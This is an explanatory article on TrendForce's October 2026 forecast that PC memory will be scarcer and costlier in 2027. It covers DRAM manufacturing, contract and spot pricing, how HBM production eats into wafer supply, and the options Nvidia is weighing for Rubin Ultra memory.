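# TrendForce's October 2026 forecast of scarcer and costlier PC memory in 2027

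## How does memory get from a silicon wafer into a PC, and how is it priced?

Dynamic random-access memory (DRAM) is a computer's working memory, which holds the programs and files in use. It stores each bit as a tiny electric charge that leaks, so the chip has to refresh it many times a second and loses its contents when the power goes off. The drive that keeps files when the computer is off uses NAND flash, a different technology with its own prices. PCs, phones, servers and AI processors all need DRAM, and a handful of companies make nearly all of it. In October 2026 the Taiwanese market research firm TrendForce forecast that DRAM for PCs would be scarcer and more expensive in 2027, because those companies are giving more of their capacity to AI data centres. Much of the argument over that forecast depends on how the chips are made, who buys them, and which of several prices a figure refers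 to.

### From wafer to module

A DRAM factory starts with a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 millimetres across. Over roughly three months, machines deposit and etch layers on it until it carries hundreds of identical rectangular circuits called dies, or more than a thousand if the dies are small. The maker tests the dies, saws the wafer apart and seals each working die in a package with metal contacts to make a chip.

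The industry measures a factory's capacity in wafers per month, but buyers need bits. Bit supply, the total storage capacity of the DRAM that makers produce in a period, equals the number of wafers times the working dies per wafer times the bits per die. A maker can raise bit supply without processing more wafers by moving to a finer manufacturing process (a new "node") that fits more bits on each wafer. TrendForce's *DRAM Industry Analysis-3Q26* (2026) describes the big makers' current expansion in these terms.

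Chip capacities are given in gigabits (Gb) and module capacities in gigabytes (GB), with eight bits to the byte. The mainstream chip has gone from 8Gb (1GB) to 16Gb (2GB), according to a report relayed by TrendForce. Eight 16Gb chips on a small circuit board make a 16GB module, the "stick" that a PC owner buys.

Memory chips get from the factory into a PC by two routes. PC makers such as Dell, HP and Lenovo buy in bulk from the DRAM makers. Module makers such as Team Group and Apacer buy chips, solder them onto boards and sell the finished modules, many of them through shops. In 2026 the DRAM makers delivered agreed amounts to both groups each quarter, according to 蘇's (2026) report on TrendForce's research, *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲*. When DRAM makers held PC makers' allotments flat or cut them late in 2025, the PC makers sought modules from the module makers, according to TrendForce's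 *DRAM Contract Price Nov. 2025* (2025).

### The kinds of DRAM and their buyers

DDR5 is the current generation of ordinary memory for PCs and servers, and DDR4 is the one before it. They don't fit the same sockets, so the owner of a DDR4 machine can't switch to DDR5 without changing the motherboard. Servers mostly use DDR5 RDIMMs, modules with an extra chip (the register) that relays commands to the memory chips, which lets one processor run many more of them. A normal desktop motherboard doesn't support RDIMMs, but their memory chips are similar to those on desktop modules and often share the same die design. PC makers and cloud companies can therefore be bidding for much the same silicon.

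Phones and thin notebooks use a low-power type of memory, LPDDR, which the manufacturer usually solders permanently in place. AI has recently become a second market for it. According to TrendForce's industry analysis, AI training and AI agents have created high demand for the LPDDR5X version, as well as for RDIMMs and HBM. Graphics cards use another type, GDDR.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is DRAM made by stacking several dies and connecting them with vertical wires through the silicon. The stack sits beside an AI processor to feed it data quickly. The buyers are companies that design or assemble AI processors, chiefly Nvidia. A gigabyte of HBM uses more wafer than a gigabyte of DDR5.

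TrendForce calls all DRAM except HBM "conventional DRAM" and divides it by use. PC DRAM goes to PC makers and module makers, server DRAM to cloud companies and server manufacturers, and mobile DRAM to phone makers. 蘇 reports that AI chips are now the main source of demand for GDDR7, the newest version of graphics DRAM. Consumer DRAM goes into televisions, network equipment and, increasingly, solid-state drives, which contain a little DRAM.

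### Who makes it

Samsung and SK hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate the DRAM business. According to TrendForce figures in Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026), Samsung took 37.8% of worldwide DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, SK hynix 28.7% and Micron 20.6%. 박's *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장* (2026) reports that another research firm, Counterpoint, has almost the same shares for the three and puts China's CXMT fourth with 9%, up from 5% a year earlier. Taiwan's Nanya is far smaller, with sales of $4.18 billion, about 2% of TrendForce's $192.6 billion total.

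These shares measure revenue, so they move with prices as well as output. Samsung's revenue rose 19.4% over the previous quarter, but its share still fell because SK hynix's revenue rose 43.4%. By Counterpoint's count, the industry's shipments in bits grew by only about 4%, so nearly all of the revenue growth came from higher prices. Revenue grew fastest among small makers of older products. Nanya's rose 59.9% as it filled gaps that the three leaders had left when they moved to newer processes.

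The leaders can leave such gaps because a DRAM line can make more than one product. Jishnu and Ansari (2026), in *AI memory boom squeezes legacy DRAM supply, pushing prices higher*, point out that the lines that make HBM also make standard DRAM for servers and PCs, and that HBM earned clearly higher margins in January 2026. But makers can't always adjust production to match demand. 蘇 reports that they raised the proportion of lower-capacity RDIMMs for the last quarter of 2026 because customers wanted them. The mix still didn't match the orders, because other components were short, packaging and testing capacity was short, and the wafer lines had limited flexibility. A wafer also takes about three months to process, so a decision to change products takes at least a quarter to affect deliveries.

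### Contract, spot and retail prices

Most DRAM is sold at a contract price, which a DRAM maker and a large buyer negotiate privately, usually for a month or a quarter. Korean newspapers call it the "fixed transaction price". It tends to move in steps. Jeong, in *DRAM, November Contract Price 'Stable'... NAND Flash Also Unchanged from Previous Month*, explains that the big changes generally come in the first month of a quarter, when the parties sign. In an earlier downturn, for example, the price fell 9.51% in October and didn't move in November. The price can also stay flat because suppliers and buyers aren't negotiating. The Asia Business Daily's *The Unfinished 'Semiconductor Cold Spell'* describes a month when this happened between chip suppliers and PC makers, and the price held at $2.21.

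Some large buyers sign long-term agreements, which reserve part of a memory maker's output for a year or more. Many of these agreements now include a price ceiling. Evertiq, citing TrendForce, says such ceilings cover nearly half of the volume customers buy. TrendForce gives this as one reason for slower price rises at the end of 2026.

The spot price is what traders and module makers pay for chips they can have immediately. DRAMeXchange, TrendForce's price service, publishes it as a daily average. For one chip, that average covers trades up to 11 a.m. Taiwan time, according to The Asia Business Daily's *DRAM Exchange Announces Statistics on the 13th*. Spot prices usually move earlier and further than contract prices, because the spot market handles a small part of the world's DRAM and a trader who expects a shortage can raise the asking price the same day. In 2025, for example, the spot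 price of one 8Gb DDR4 chip rose from $2.40 on 21 May to $8.95 by early November, according to Financial News, a South Korean daily. The contract price of a nearly identical chip was about $2.10 in May, calculated from the monthly increases in The Asia Business Daily's *DRAM Fixed Transaction Price Surges for Fourth Consecutive Month in July*, and had reached only $7.00 in October (Financial News, 2025).

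The spot price sometimes predicts the contract price, but it would have been a misleading guide in February 2026. TrendForce's *DRAM Contract Price Feb. 2026* (2026) reports that the spot market paused that month while contract prices surged. The contract price of the 8Gb chip then held at $13 for a month, but it had risen to $20 by May. By November 2026, the two prices were again moving in different directions. Sellers on the spot market were cutting prices to clear their stock, especially DDR4, and buyers were holding off in case prices fell further, according to 서 (2026) in *D램·낸드 현물가격 약세…값 내려도 구매자 '관망'*. The contract price of PC DRAM set another record that month.

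Retail prices come last in the chain. They include the shop's and the module maker's margins, and they depend on what the seller paid for the stock, perhaps months earlier. Finished computers also lag. 蘇 reports that notebooks built with the more expensive memory would enter stocks only in the last quarter of 2026, long after the steepest contract increases.

Published percentages are also easy to misread because they can cover different groups of products. For the fourth quarter of 2026, TrendForce expected contract prices to rise by 10–15% for conventional DRAM, 13–18% for PC DRAM alone, and 15–20% for all DRAM including HBM. Including HBM can also lower the average. For the first quarter of 2026, TrendForce had projected a rise of 90–95% for conventional DRAM but 80–85% with HBM included.

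### Where the numbers come from

Contracts between DRAM makers and their customers are confidential, and no public exchange records them. TrendForce, which owns DRAMeXchange, sells information about contract prices. TrendForce's *DRAM Contract Price Nov. 2023* (2023) reports that Micron had issued no quotes in October and that some buyers had rejected the first quotes from the two Korean makers. TrendForce's *DRAM Contract Price Oct. 2025* (2025) reports that SK hynix settled quickly with PC makers, while Samsung held out for bigger increases and Micron drew out the talks. Details like these come from the buyers or sellers involved. The published contract price is therefore an informed estimate of what they agreed, with no audited record of sales behind it.

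TrendForce sells the results by subscription, as monthly contract price reports and spreadsheets, quarterly price forecasts and longer industry analyses. The likely customers are firms that negotiate over DRAM and investors who trade those firms' shares. TrendForce publishes the headline numbers free in press releases, and news agencies repeat them worldwide. Sellers and buyers both have an interest in how high the figure is, since it can serve as a reference point in their next talks. They use it anyway, partly because they lack a better public source and partly because DRAMeXchange has followed the same chip since June 2016, so prices can be compared across years.

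### The contract price from 2025 to October 2026

That chip is an 8Gb DDR4 part, listed as "DDR4 8Gb 1Gx8" (about a billion addresses with eight bits at each). Its price is a good guide to the direction of PC memory prices but not to their level. In September 2026 it cost $26, or $3.25 per gigabit, compared with Counterpoint's average of $1.90 for all DRAM that quarter. The largest makers have been winding down DDR4, an old product, and it has become more expensive than its successor, DDR5. In November 2025 TrendForce saw the price gap between DDR4 and DDR5 modules widening. The figures below therefore probably overstate what a PC maker pays for the same amount of new DDR5.

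The chip cost $2.90 in June 2016. Its recent climb started from a low point, after the price fell sharply twice in autumn 2024 and then stayed flat for several months. By February 2026, the price was nearly eight times its level of the previous April, according to Financial News' *Memory Prices Rose Again in February* (2026). Financial News' *PC DRAM Prices, Which Had Slowed, Are Rising Again* (2026) put the increase over a year at roughly tenfold. The Asia Business Daily's *What Will Retail Investors Do With No Ammo Left?* (2026) called May's $20 the highest price since tracking began. The latest figure is $27.50 for October, up 5.77% on September, from the Chinese financial newswire Cailian Press (财联社) in *10月DRAM价格再创新高，机构：四季度涨价态势延续* (2026).

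| Month | Contract price, 8Gb DDR4 chip | Multiple of April 2025 | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 | $1.65 | 1.0 | The Asia Business Daily |
| July 2025 | $3.90 | 2.4 | The Asia Business Daily |
| October 2025 | $7.00 | 4.2 | Financial News |
| February 2026 | $13.00 | 7.9 | Financial News |
| March 2026 | $13.00 | 7.9 | The Asia Business Daily |
| April 2026 | $16.00 | 9.7 | Financial News |
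| May 2026 | $20.00 | 12.1 | The Asia Business Daily |
| September 2026 | $26.00 | 15.8 | 财联社 |
| October 2026 | $27.50 | 16.7 | 财联社 |

Rojas (2026), in *A basic memory chip for everyday laptops hit $27.50 in October*, gives the right price but wrongly calls it the nineteenth monthly record in a row. The price didn't fall in any of the nineteen months from April 2025 to October 2026, but it was flat in March 2026, so October was the seventh rise in a row. This fits with Edaily's *낸드값 23개월 만에 꺾였다…D램 상승폭도 둔화* (2026), where November is the eighth. The early rises weren't records either, since the $7.00 price in October 2025 only took the chip back to a level last seen in December 2018. The monthly increases have been getting smaller, from 25% in May 2026 to less than 6% in October.

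## What did TrendForce forecast in October 2026?

The forecast comes from a report that TrendForce sells to subscribers under the number RP261021BP, whose digits match the date 21 October 2026. The Russian technology site 3DNews summarised the report on 22 October, and 快科技's *PC玩家又挨一刀 内存涨价不算完* (2026) summarised it in Chinese a day later. Most of what the public knows about the report comes from these two articles.

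### The two press summaries

According to 3DNews, supply will limit the amount of memory that goes into PCs in 2027. Other parts of the market will draw chips away, and memory makers will serve PCs last. Prices will keep rising, and most of the industry's added capacity will not arrive until around 2029.

快科技, a Chinese technology news outlet, similarly reports that TrendForce expects the supply of DRAM to the PC market to shrink in 2027, which would make consumer memory scarcer and more expensive. Makers can add only limited capacity before a new wave of factories opens in 2029. According to the article, prices rose in 2026 mainly because AI data centres outbid other buyers while Samsung, SK hynix and Micron ran at full capacity, whereas in 2027 the supply for PCs may also shrink.

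快科技 emphatically reports that TrendForce's analysts predict an actual fall in PC memory supply, which means PC makers would get fewer bits in 2027 than in 2026. This is a stronger claim than saying supply will be limited, since PC makers could then still get more memory than in 2026, just less than they want. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) and, in Chinese, 蘇 both report more cautious wording from TrendForce's press release on fourth-quarter prices three weeks earlier, which said only that PC DRAM supply could decline in 2027. TrendForce may have become more confident by late October, or the press may have dropped the hedge.

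There is also no public figure for the size of the fall. 快科技 doesn't give one, and neither do TrendForce's press releases of July and September. The forecast as the press reported it would fit a drop of either 2% or 20%, which would affect PC buyers very differently.

快科技's article includes some points that it doesn't clearly attribute to TrendForce and that probably aren't TrendForce's. It says that AI workstation cards use the same GDDR chips as gaming cards but three times as many, and that small AI computers such as Nvidia's DGX Spark hold as much LPDDR as eight ordinary notebooks. It also argues that companies can't put off replacing their PCs forever, so the purchases they delayed in 2026 will happen in 2027 or 2028, when there won't be enough memory for them. That last argument is hard to reconcile with TrendForce's expectation that notebook and phone shipments will fall again in 2027.

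Some English-language coverage calls the shortage the "RAMpocalypse", which also seems to be a term journalists coined. Khan's *SK Hynix Warns DRAM Supply Growth Will Lag Demand Through 2028* links to a story with the word in its headline, but that story is about AMD graphics card prices.

### What TrendForce had already published

TrendForce had already published much of the October forecast on 30 July, in its free outlook *Diverging Memory Market Outlook in 2027 as DRAM Supply Remains Tight* (2026), which covers DRAM as a whole. It expected demand to grow faster than supply and prices to keep rising. It forecast that server shipments would grow by more than the 17% it recorded for 2026, and that each AI server would carry more memory. It expected new production lines to add substantially to supply only in 2028. That is a year earlier than the date in the October summaries, though the two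 dates may refer to different factories.

TrendForce measures the shortage with a "sufficiency ratio", the percentage by which supply exceeds demand, so a negative ratio means a shortage. It put the ratio for DRAM at about −1% to −2% in 2026 and expected a wider gap in 2027, without saying how much wider. A gap of 1–2% can raise prices a lot, as it did in 2026, because cloud companies have kept buying as prices rose. Prices then rise until buyers who can't pay as much cut their orders by enough to cover the shortfall. The ratio covers the whole DRAM market, so the shortfall for PCs alone could be much larger.

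TrendForce predicted the opposite for flash storage. It expected supply to loosen in the second half of 2027 and the sufficiency ratio to turn positive for the year. AI companies are also buying a lot of flash, and weak notebook and phone sales hold back demand for both products. The main difference is in supply, because flash makers will have new factories running in time and have no equivalent of HBM using up their wafers.

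The July outlook also included a caveat that 快科技 left out of its summary. The big cloud companies were spending at record levels, and some were spending more cash than they took in. If memory stays expensive through 2027, it will take up a larger share of their budgets, and TrendForce called their response a key variable. The forecast of scarcity therefore depends on a few companies continuing to spend.

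TrendForce had written in its third-quarter forecast that the shift of capacity to servers was already reducing the supply of PC DRAM. The makers' delivery agreements for 2026 probably explain why TrendForce expects the decline in 2027 and not sooner. Once those run out, the makers can offer PC customers less.

TrendForce's *Rising Costs Threaten Notebook Demand in 2027* (2026), released on 8 October, says the main risk to the notebook market in 2027 has shifted from a lack of components to the effect of higher costs on demand. Less than two weeks later came a report whose main point, according to press summaries, was a lack of supply. Both can be true. If memory makers supply less to PCs and charge more for it, notebooks become more expensive and fewer people buy them, so notebook makers end up with about as much memory as they can use. But then "harder to obtain" is a misleading description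 of 2027, because the shortage would mostly show up as a high price.

### Does TrendForce blame HBM?

In 蘇's account of TrendForce's 30 September forecast, the sentence about PC DRAM attributes the possible decline in capacity to a shift to "server applications" and doesn't mention HBM. Evertiq gives the same reason, and 快科技's summary of the October report doesn't mention HBM either. News stories often give HBM as the reason for the expected PC memory shortage, however. HardverFokusz.hu's *Jelentős áremelkedés várható a memóriapiacon* (2026), a less detailed Hungarian report on the September forecast, attributes the possible decline to makers' focus on HBM and server products.

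"Server applications" is ambiguous. It could include HBM, which goes into AI servers. But TrendForce seems to have meant mostly ordinary server memory, since the next topic in its third-quarter forecast is general-purpose servers and the RDIMMs they use.

TrendForce had named HBM in July as a cause of the general DRAM shortage. Its 30 July outlook says HBM needs so much more wafer area per bit that starting more wafers doesn't raise bit supply in proportion. According to the public abstract of TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2026), dated 22 July, HBM and SOCAMM, a small server module built from LPDDR chips, are taking up more and more wafer capacity and squeezing the supply of RDIMMs. GII Korea, which resells TrendForce's research, similarly describes HBM as crowding out traditional server DRAM in the 2027 outlook.

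Together, these statements suggest that HBM affects PCs mostly indirectly. HBM takes wafers that could have made RDIMMs, server customers still want RDIMMs, and memory makers find the capacity by cutting back on PC memory. TrendForce's public statements support each step, but the chain as a whole is an inference. The press summaries are not enough to show that the October report attributes the PC shortage to HBM, so "AI and server demand" is a safer description of the cause.

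### The price forecasts for the end of 2026

The October report appeared between two sets of TrendForce price figures, and articles about it sometimes mix them up. The first set, from 30 September, includes a forecast that conventional DRAM prices would rise 10–15% in the fourth quarter, after an estimated 13–18% in the third. According to Evertiq, TrendForce attributes the slowdown partly to sellers having already pushed through large increases earlier in the year. Together, the two quarters' increases would raise prices by 24–36% in six months.

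With HBM included, the DRAM price increase grows rather than shrinks, from 8–13% in the third quarter to 15–20% in the fourth. So HBM must be raising the average, either because its own price is rising faster or because it makes up more of what the makers sell. 快科技 quotes 15–20% as TrendForce's forecast for memory at the end of the year, but that figure is for DRAM with HBM included, and also for flash, not for PC memory.

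The PC figure appeared at the end of October in 24/7 Wall St.'s *PC DRAM prices jump 13%-18% in Q4 as notebook demand collapses* (2026). The article took it from a post by the X account Wall St. Engine, so it is third-hand. It is still plausible, because it is only slightly above the forecast for conventional DRAM as a whole.

PC makers accepted such increases even as their own sales fell. According to 蘇, they expected DRAM supply to stay tight in 2027 and kept buying actively, which supported the price. The forecast of a shortage in 2027 may therefore have helped to raise prices in 2026. It may also have led PC makers to make some purchases early, which would leave them needing less memory in 2027 than they otherwise would.

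### What would show in 2027 that the forecast was right or wrong?

TrendForce forecast that PC memory will be scarce and expensive in 2027. Scarcity and high prices often occur together, but either could occur without the other. According to 快科技, prices rose in 2026 mainly because of demand.

In the strong version of the scarcity claim, which 快科技 reports, Samsung, SK hynix, Micron and their smaller rivals will ship fewer bits of PC DRAM in 2027 than in 2026. Lower shipments alone wouldn't prove scarcity, though, because PC makers might be ordering less. TrendForce expects notebook shipments to drop by a low-single-digit percentage in 2027. If memory makers ship 3% fewer bits and PC makers build 3% fewer machines with the same amount of memory in each, there is no shortage.

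If shipments of PC DRAM fall while its contract price rises, the cause is mostly limited supply and TrendForce was right, but if both fall, the cause is mostly weak demand. Reports from the negotiations would be more direct evidence. A PC maker faces a real shortage if it asks for more than its allotment and doesn't get it, but not if it turns down part of its allotment. In November 2026, TrendForce reported that unsold computers had led some PC makers to adjust their memory purchases for 2027, a hint that some were turning down part of their allotments. TechPowerUp carried the release as *Mounting Finished-Goods Inventories Prompt Some PC OEMs to Adjust Memory Procurement Plans*.

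Outsiders will find the quantity hard to check because the big makers usually publish shipment growth for all their DRAM, not for the part that goes into PCs. TrendForce estimates that part itself, so its own data may well be the best available test of the scarcity claim.

The price claim is easier to check, but it has a weak and a strong form. The weak form, that PC memory will cost more on average in 2027 than in 2026, is close to certain because prices rose so much during 2026. Based on monthly prices reported in the press, the 8Gb DDR4 chip that TrendForce tracks will have averaged between $20 and $22 in 2026, compared with $27.50 in October. If the price fell to $23 in January and stayed there all year, 2027 would still be the more expensive year. Higher average prices in 2027 would therefore be very weak evidence of TrendForce's forecasting skill.

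3DNews reports the strong form of the forecast, that prices will keep rising. This would be true if the contract price of PC DRAM rose in most quarters of 2027 and ended the year clearly above its level in the last quarter of 2026. It would be false if the price levelled off in the spring, even at a record high. TrendForce's later statements lean towards something in between. In November it forecast that general-purpose DRAM prices would rise by 5–10%, 3–8%, 0–5% and 0–5% in the four quarters of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). Those increases compound to 8–31% over the year. By the end of that month, TrendForce expected prices to stabilise in 2027 and fall in 2028, according to the headline of Morales's *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim* (2026). A flat second half of 2027 would fit both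 later forecasts but contradict 3DNews' version of the October report.

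## How does making HBM reduce the supply of ordinary memory?

A wafer made into HBM yields about a third as many bits as one made into DDR5, because HBM chips need more silicon per bit and more of them fail during manufacturing. So when memory makers switch wafers from DDR5 to HBM, other customers lose about three gigabytes for every gigabyte that AI customers gain.

### How makers build an HBM stack

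AI processors need memory that can deliver a lot of data per second. Each time a language model produces another word or piece of a word, the processor must reread the model's parameters from memory, and it often spends more time waiting for data than calculating. HBM is faster than ordinary memory mainly because it has a much wider connection. Patel, Xie and Bennett (2025), in *Scaling the Memory Wall*, count more than a thousand wires between the processor and each stack of HBM3E, the main generation in 2025. A DDR5 module has 64 data wires. The HBM wires have to be short and very close together, so the stack has to sit right next to the processor. HBM fits along only two of the processor's edges, so makers stack the dies instead of laying them side by side.

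Building a stack takes these steps:

1. **DRAM dies.** The maker processes a wafer much as it would for DDR5, but with a different die design that leaves room for vertical connections.
2. **Vertical connections.** Machines etch deep, narrow holes into the silicon and fill them with metal. These through-silicon vias (TSVs) will carry power and data between the layers.
3. **Thinning.** The maker attaches the wafer to a second wafer for support and grinds its back away until the ends of the TSVs show. Twelve DRAM dies and a base die have to fit into a height of 720 micrometres in HBM3E, or about 55 micrometres each. An unthinned wafer is 775 micrometres thick.
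4. **Bumps.** The maker adds tiny metal contacts to both sides of the wafer. The top die of a stack is simpler, because it needs contacts on only one side and no TSVs.
5. **Stacking.** After sawing the wafer apart, the maker bonds 8 or 12 DRAM dies on top of one another. The TSVs are only about 40 micrometres apart, so the bonding machines have to position each die to within a few micrometres or better.
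6. **Base die.** At the bottom of the stack is a logic chip that connects the DRAM to the processor. It takes extra silicon but adds no storage.
7. **Packaging.** TSMC or another packaging company mounts the finished stacks beside the processor on an interposer, a thin layer with much finer wiring than a circuit board can carry.

The base die doesn't always use a memory maker's own wafers. Micron makes the base die for HBM4, the 2026 generation, in its own factories. It has arranged for TSMC to make the one for HBM4E, the next generation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra*.

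The TSVs add the most area. Patel and colleagues report that an SK hynix DDR4 chip stores 0.296 gigabits per square millimetre, while the company's HBM3 die stores 0.16. A maker would therefore need 1.85 times as much silicon to make the same number of bits as HBM3, even if every die and every stack worked.

Some stacks fail, because thin dies warp and break easily and one bad layer can ruin a whole stack. If each layer bonds successfully 99% of the time, the chance that a stack of *n* layers works is 0.99 to the power of *n*, or 92% for 8 layers, 89% for 12 and 85% for 16. (Patel and colleagues use the same example but give 87% for 12 layers, which is slightly too low.) With a success rate of 98% per layer, only 78% of 12-layer stacks would work. Each failed stack also wastes the good dies in it. Real stacks do somewhat worse than this simple model, because slight unevenness that is harmless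 in one layer can add up over many.

Still, makers probably lose more before stacking than during it. If 89% of stacks work, the maker needs only about 13% more dies than it would with perfect stacking. Patel and colleagues think yield is a bigger problem on the wafer itself. One difficulty is that the TSVs have to deliver enough power to the dies at the top of the stack, especially when the memory refreshes itself. All three big makers get a lower yield from HBM than from their ordinary DRAM, and in August 2025 Samsung's was the lowest.

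### The trade ratio

The industry measures the combined effect of these losses with a "trade ratio", which is the number of wafers needed for a given amount of HBM divided by the number needed for the same amount of DDR5. In Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025), chief executive Sanjay Mehrotra put the ratio at 3 to 1 and said it increases with each generation of HBM. The figure presumably describes HBM3E, because Micron hadn't yet started volume production of HBM4.

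There is no equally clear figure for HBM4. Otto (2026), in *Micron*, reports that Manish Bhatia, who runs Micron's operations, put the ratio at "more than three" in May 2026 and expected it to keep rising. dafinchi.ai's *MU (2025 - Q3)*, an automated summary of Micron's June 2025 earnings call, puts it above 3 for HBM4 and moving towards 4. In the *Q3 2026 Micron Technology Inc Earnings Call*, held in June 2026, Mehrotra again mentioned the rising ratio as one of the pressures on the supply of other memory, but gave no number. The best public estimate for HBM4 is therefore between 3 and 4. The ratio is probably rising partly because HBM4 has twice as many data connections per stack as HBM3E, and these take up space on every die.

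Micron's ratio of 3 to 1 seems plausible. The SK hynix densities account for a factor of 1.85, and an 89% stacking yield raises that to about 2.1. To reach 3, the share of good dies on an HBM wafer would have to be about 70% of the share on an ordinary wafer. That's a big gap, but it fits with what Patel and colleagues say about yields on the wafer. The calculation is rough, since it mixes an older pair of products with Micron's ratio for newer ones.

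Each processor in Nvidia's current Vera Rubin generation has 288 GB of HBM. At 3 to 1, that memory uses the wafer capacity of 864 GB of DDR5, enough for 27 kits of 32 GB, the pair of 16 GB modules that many people put in a gaming PC. Nvidia's NVL72 rack holds 72 of these processors, so the HBM in one rack uses the capacity of 1,944 kits, or 2,592 at 4 to 1. Many of those wafers would otherwise have gone into servers or phones, so the loss to PC owners is smaller than these figures.

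If a factory processes 100 wafers of DDR5 and each yields one unit of bits, it produces 100 units. If it moves 10 of those wafers to HBM at a trade ratio of 3, it produces 90 units of DDR5 and 3.3 units of HBM. Its total bit output falls by 6.7%, to 93.3 units, although it still processes 100 wafers. In general, moving a fraction *f* of the wafers at a trade ratio of *r* reduces total bits by *f* × (1 − 1/*r*).

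DDR5 buyers lose 10% of their supply, not 6.7%, because they can't use the HBM. If the factory moves a fixed 10 wafers, the trade ratio doesn't affect that 10%. The ratio matters when AI customers order a fixed number of gigabytes. To deliver the same 3.3 units of HBM at 4 to 1, the factory would have to move 13.3 wafers, and the supply of DDR5 would fall by 13.3%. A rising trade ratio therefore takes more wafers away from other products even if HBM orders don't grow.

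### How many wafers go into HBM?

HBM already uses about a fifth of the wafers that go into DRAM. TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026), published on 2 June, estimates its share of wafers and of bits for three years:

| End of year | HBM's share of DRAM wafers | HBM's share of DRAM bits | Implied trade ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | 18% | 8% | 2.5 |
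| 2026 | 22% | 9% | 2.9 |
| 2027 (forecast in June 2026) | 30% | 13% | 2.9 |

The last column is calculated from the other two. In 2026, for example, HBM uses 22 wafers for every 78 used by other DRAM but produces only 9 bits for every 91, so it needs about 2.9 times as many wafers per bit.

TrendForce's figures are a useful check on Micron, which sells memory and benefits if customers believe it will stay scarce. They suggest that Micron isn't exaggerating by much, if at all. The implied ratio is slightly below 3, but it would be higher if it compared HBM with DDR5 alone instead of all other DRAM, which includes older products such as DDR4 that get fewer bits out of a wafer. The figures are also rounded, so the 2025 ratio could be anywhere from 2.3 to 2.8. TrendForce probably gets much of its information from the memory makers, though, so the check isn't fully independent.

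If HBM's share of wafers rises from 22% to 30% in 2027, the share left for everything else falls from 78% to 70%. The makers would have to process 11% more wafers in total to keep the number of non-HBM wafers the same. In May, TrendForce (2026) expected the growing use of wafers for HBM to give the makers more bargaining power over conventional DRAM prices.

Demand for HBM is growing because AI companies are buying more processors and many processors carry more memory. According to TrendForce's June estimates, many of the custom AI chips that cloud companies design went from 96 or 192 GB of HBM to 216 or 288 GB in 2026. For 2027, TrendForce expected more growth from Google's TPU chips and Nvidia's next processor, Rubin Ultra.

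TrendForce's *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026), released on 4 August, forecasts that HBM shipments, measured in bits, will grow by 50–60% in 2027 but still fall short of demand. Micron's customers seem to be planning for that shortage. 鲍's *美光电话会* reports that Micron said on its 30 September call that it had already signed agreements for most of its 2027 HBM supply and expected HBM demand to grow faster than demand for conventional DRAM until 2028. These agreements make it harder for Micron to move wafers from HBM back to other products if PC makers offer more money.

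Makers also can't convert every DDR5 line to HBM at short notice, because HBM needs extra machines for the TSVs and the bumps. Patel and colleagues call the TSV machines the main bottleneck. This limits how quickly makers can move wafers from other products to HBM.

The August forecast is hard to reconcile with the June one. TrendForce's *AI Wave & DRAM Deficits* (2026), a subscriber report from late July, forecasts that total DRAM bit supply will grow by 24% in 2027. For HBM's share of that total to rise from 9% to 13%, HBM bits would have to grow by about 79%, or by at least 63% after allowing for rounding. The 50–60% growth forecast in August would bring the share to only 11–12%. The June shares are for the end of each year and the August forecast is for the year as a whole, which could explain some of the difference. TrendForce may also have lowered its expectations for HBM over the summer,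 in which case 30% of wafers is now too high. The July report still forecasts a rise in the share, but its public abstract doesn't give a new figure.

With either forecast, the supply of ordinary DRAM would grow in 2027. If HBM makes up 9% of bits in 2026 and grows by 50–60%, while all DRAM grows by 24%, the rest of DRAM grows by about 20%. If the makers could use the wafers for the extra HBM to make ordinary memory instead, the supply of ordinary memory would grow by about 37% at a trade ratio of 3. HBM would absorb almost half of the possible increase, but that can't by itself make the supply of PC memory fall. PC memory supply would fall only if servers and other products took more than the whole 20% increase.

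HBM production may also continue to use many wafers after the present shortage ends. In September 2025, TechInsights' *Wafer Demand Forecast Summary Q3 2025 Update* (2025) projected that DRAM's share of all wafers used for chips would rise from 16% to nearly 21% by 2030, and attributed DRAM's large share to the size of HBM dies.

### What difference does Nvidia's Rubin Ultra make?

Nvidia plans to launch its Rubin Ultra AI processor in the second half of 2027. The processor's memory matters for the whole market because Nvidia is the largest buyer of HBM, and Patel and colleagues expected it to remain so in 2027. TrendForce reports that Nvidia planned to use 12-layer stacks of HBM4E until the middle of 2026, when it began to consider 8-layer HBM4E, 12-layer HBM4 and 8-layer HBM4 instead.

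TrendForce gives two reasons. Nvidia doesn't know whether 12-layer HBM4E will pass its tests and reach a good yield in time. And the general shortage of DRAM limits how many wafers the makers can give to HBM. The squeeze works in both directions, then, with strong demand for ordinary server memory also holding back HBM. (Server memory had become more profitable per wafer than HBM by early 2026.)

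The technology site The Information reported in August that Nvidia had tested samples with less memory. According to *HBM 부족에 엔비디아도 사양 조정…'루빈 울트라' 메모리 축소 검토* (권, 2026), Nvidia tested at least three such samples, some with 192 or 256 GB. Those capacities match two of TrendForce's four options if each processor has eight stacks, HBM4 dies hold 3 GB and HBM4E dies hold 4 GB. The same assumptions give 384 GB for the original plan, as TrendForce expected in June, and 288 GB for 12-layer HBM4, as in Vera Rubin. The table uses these capacities to estimate how much DDR5 the makers could produce from the same wafers.

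| Rubin Ultra option | HBM per processor | DRAM dies | Equivalent in DDR5, at 3 to 1 | Kits of 32 GB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12-layer HBM4E | 384 GB | 96 | 1,152 GB | 36 |
| 12-layer HBM4 | 288 GB | 96 | 864 GB | 27 |
| 8-layer HBM4E | 256 GB | 64 | 768 GB | 24 |
| 8-layer HBM4 | 192 GB | 64 | 576 GB | 18 |

The real equivalents are probably higher, especially for HBM4E, because the trade ratio is above 3 and rising.

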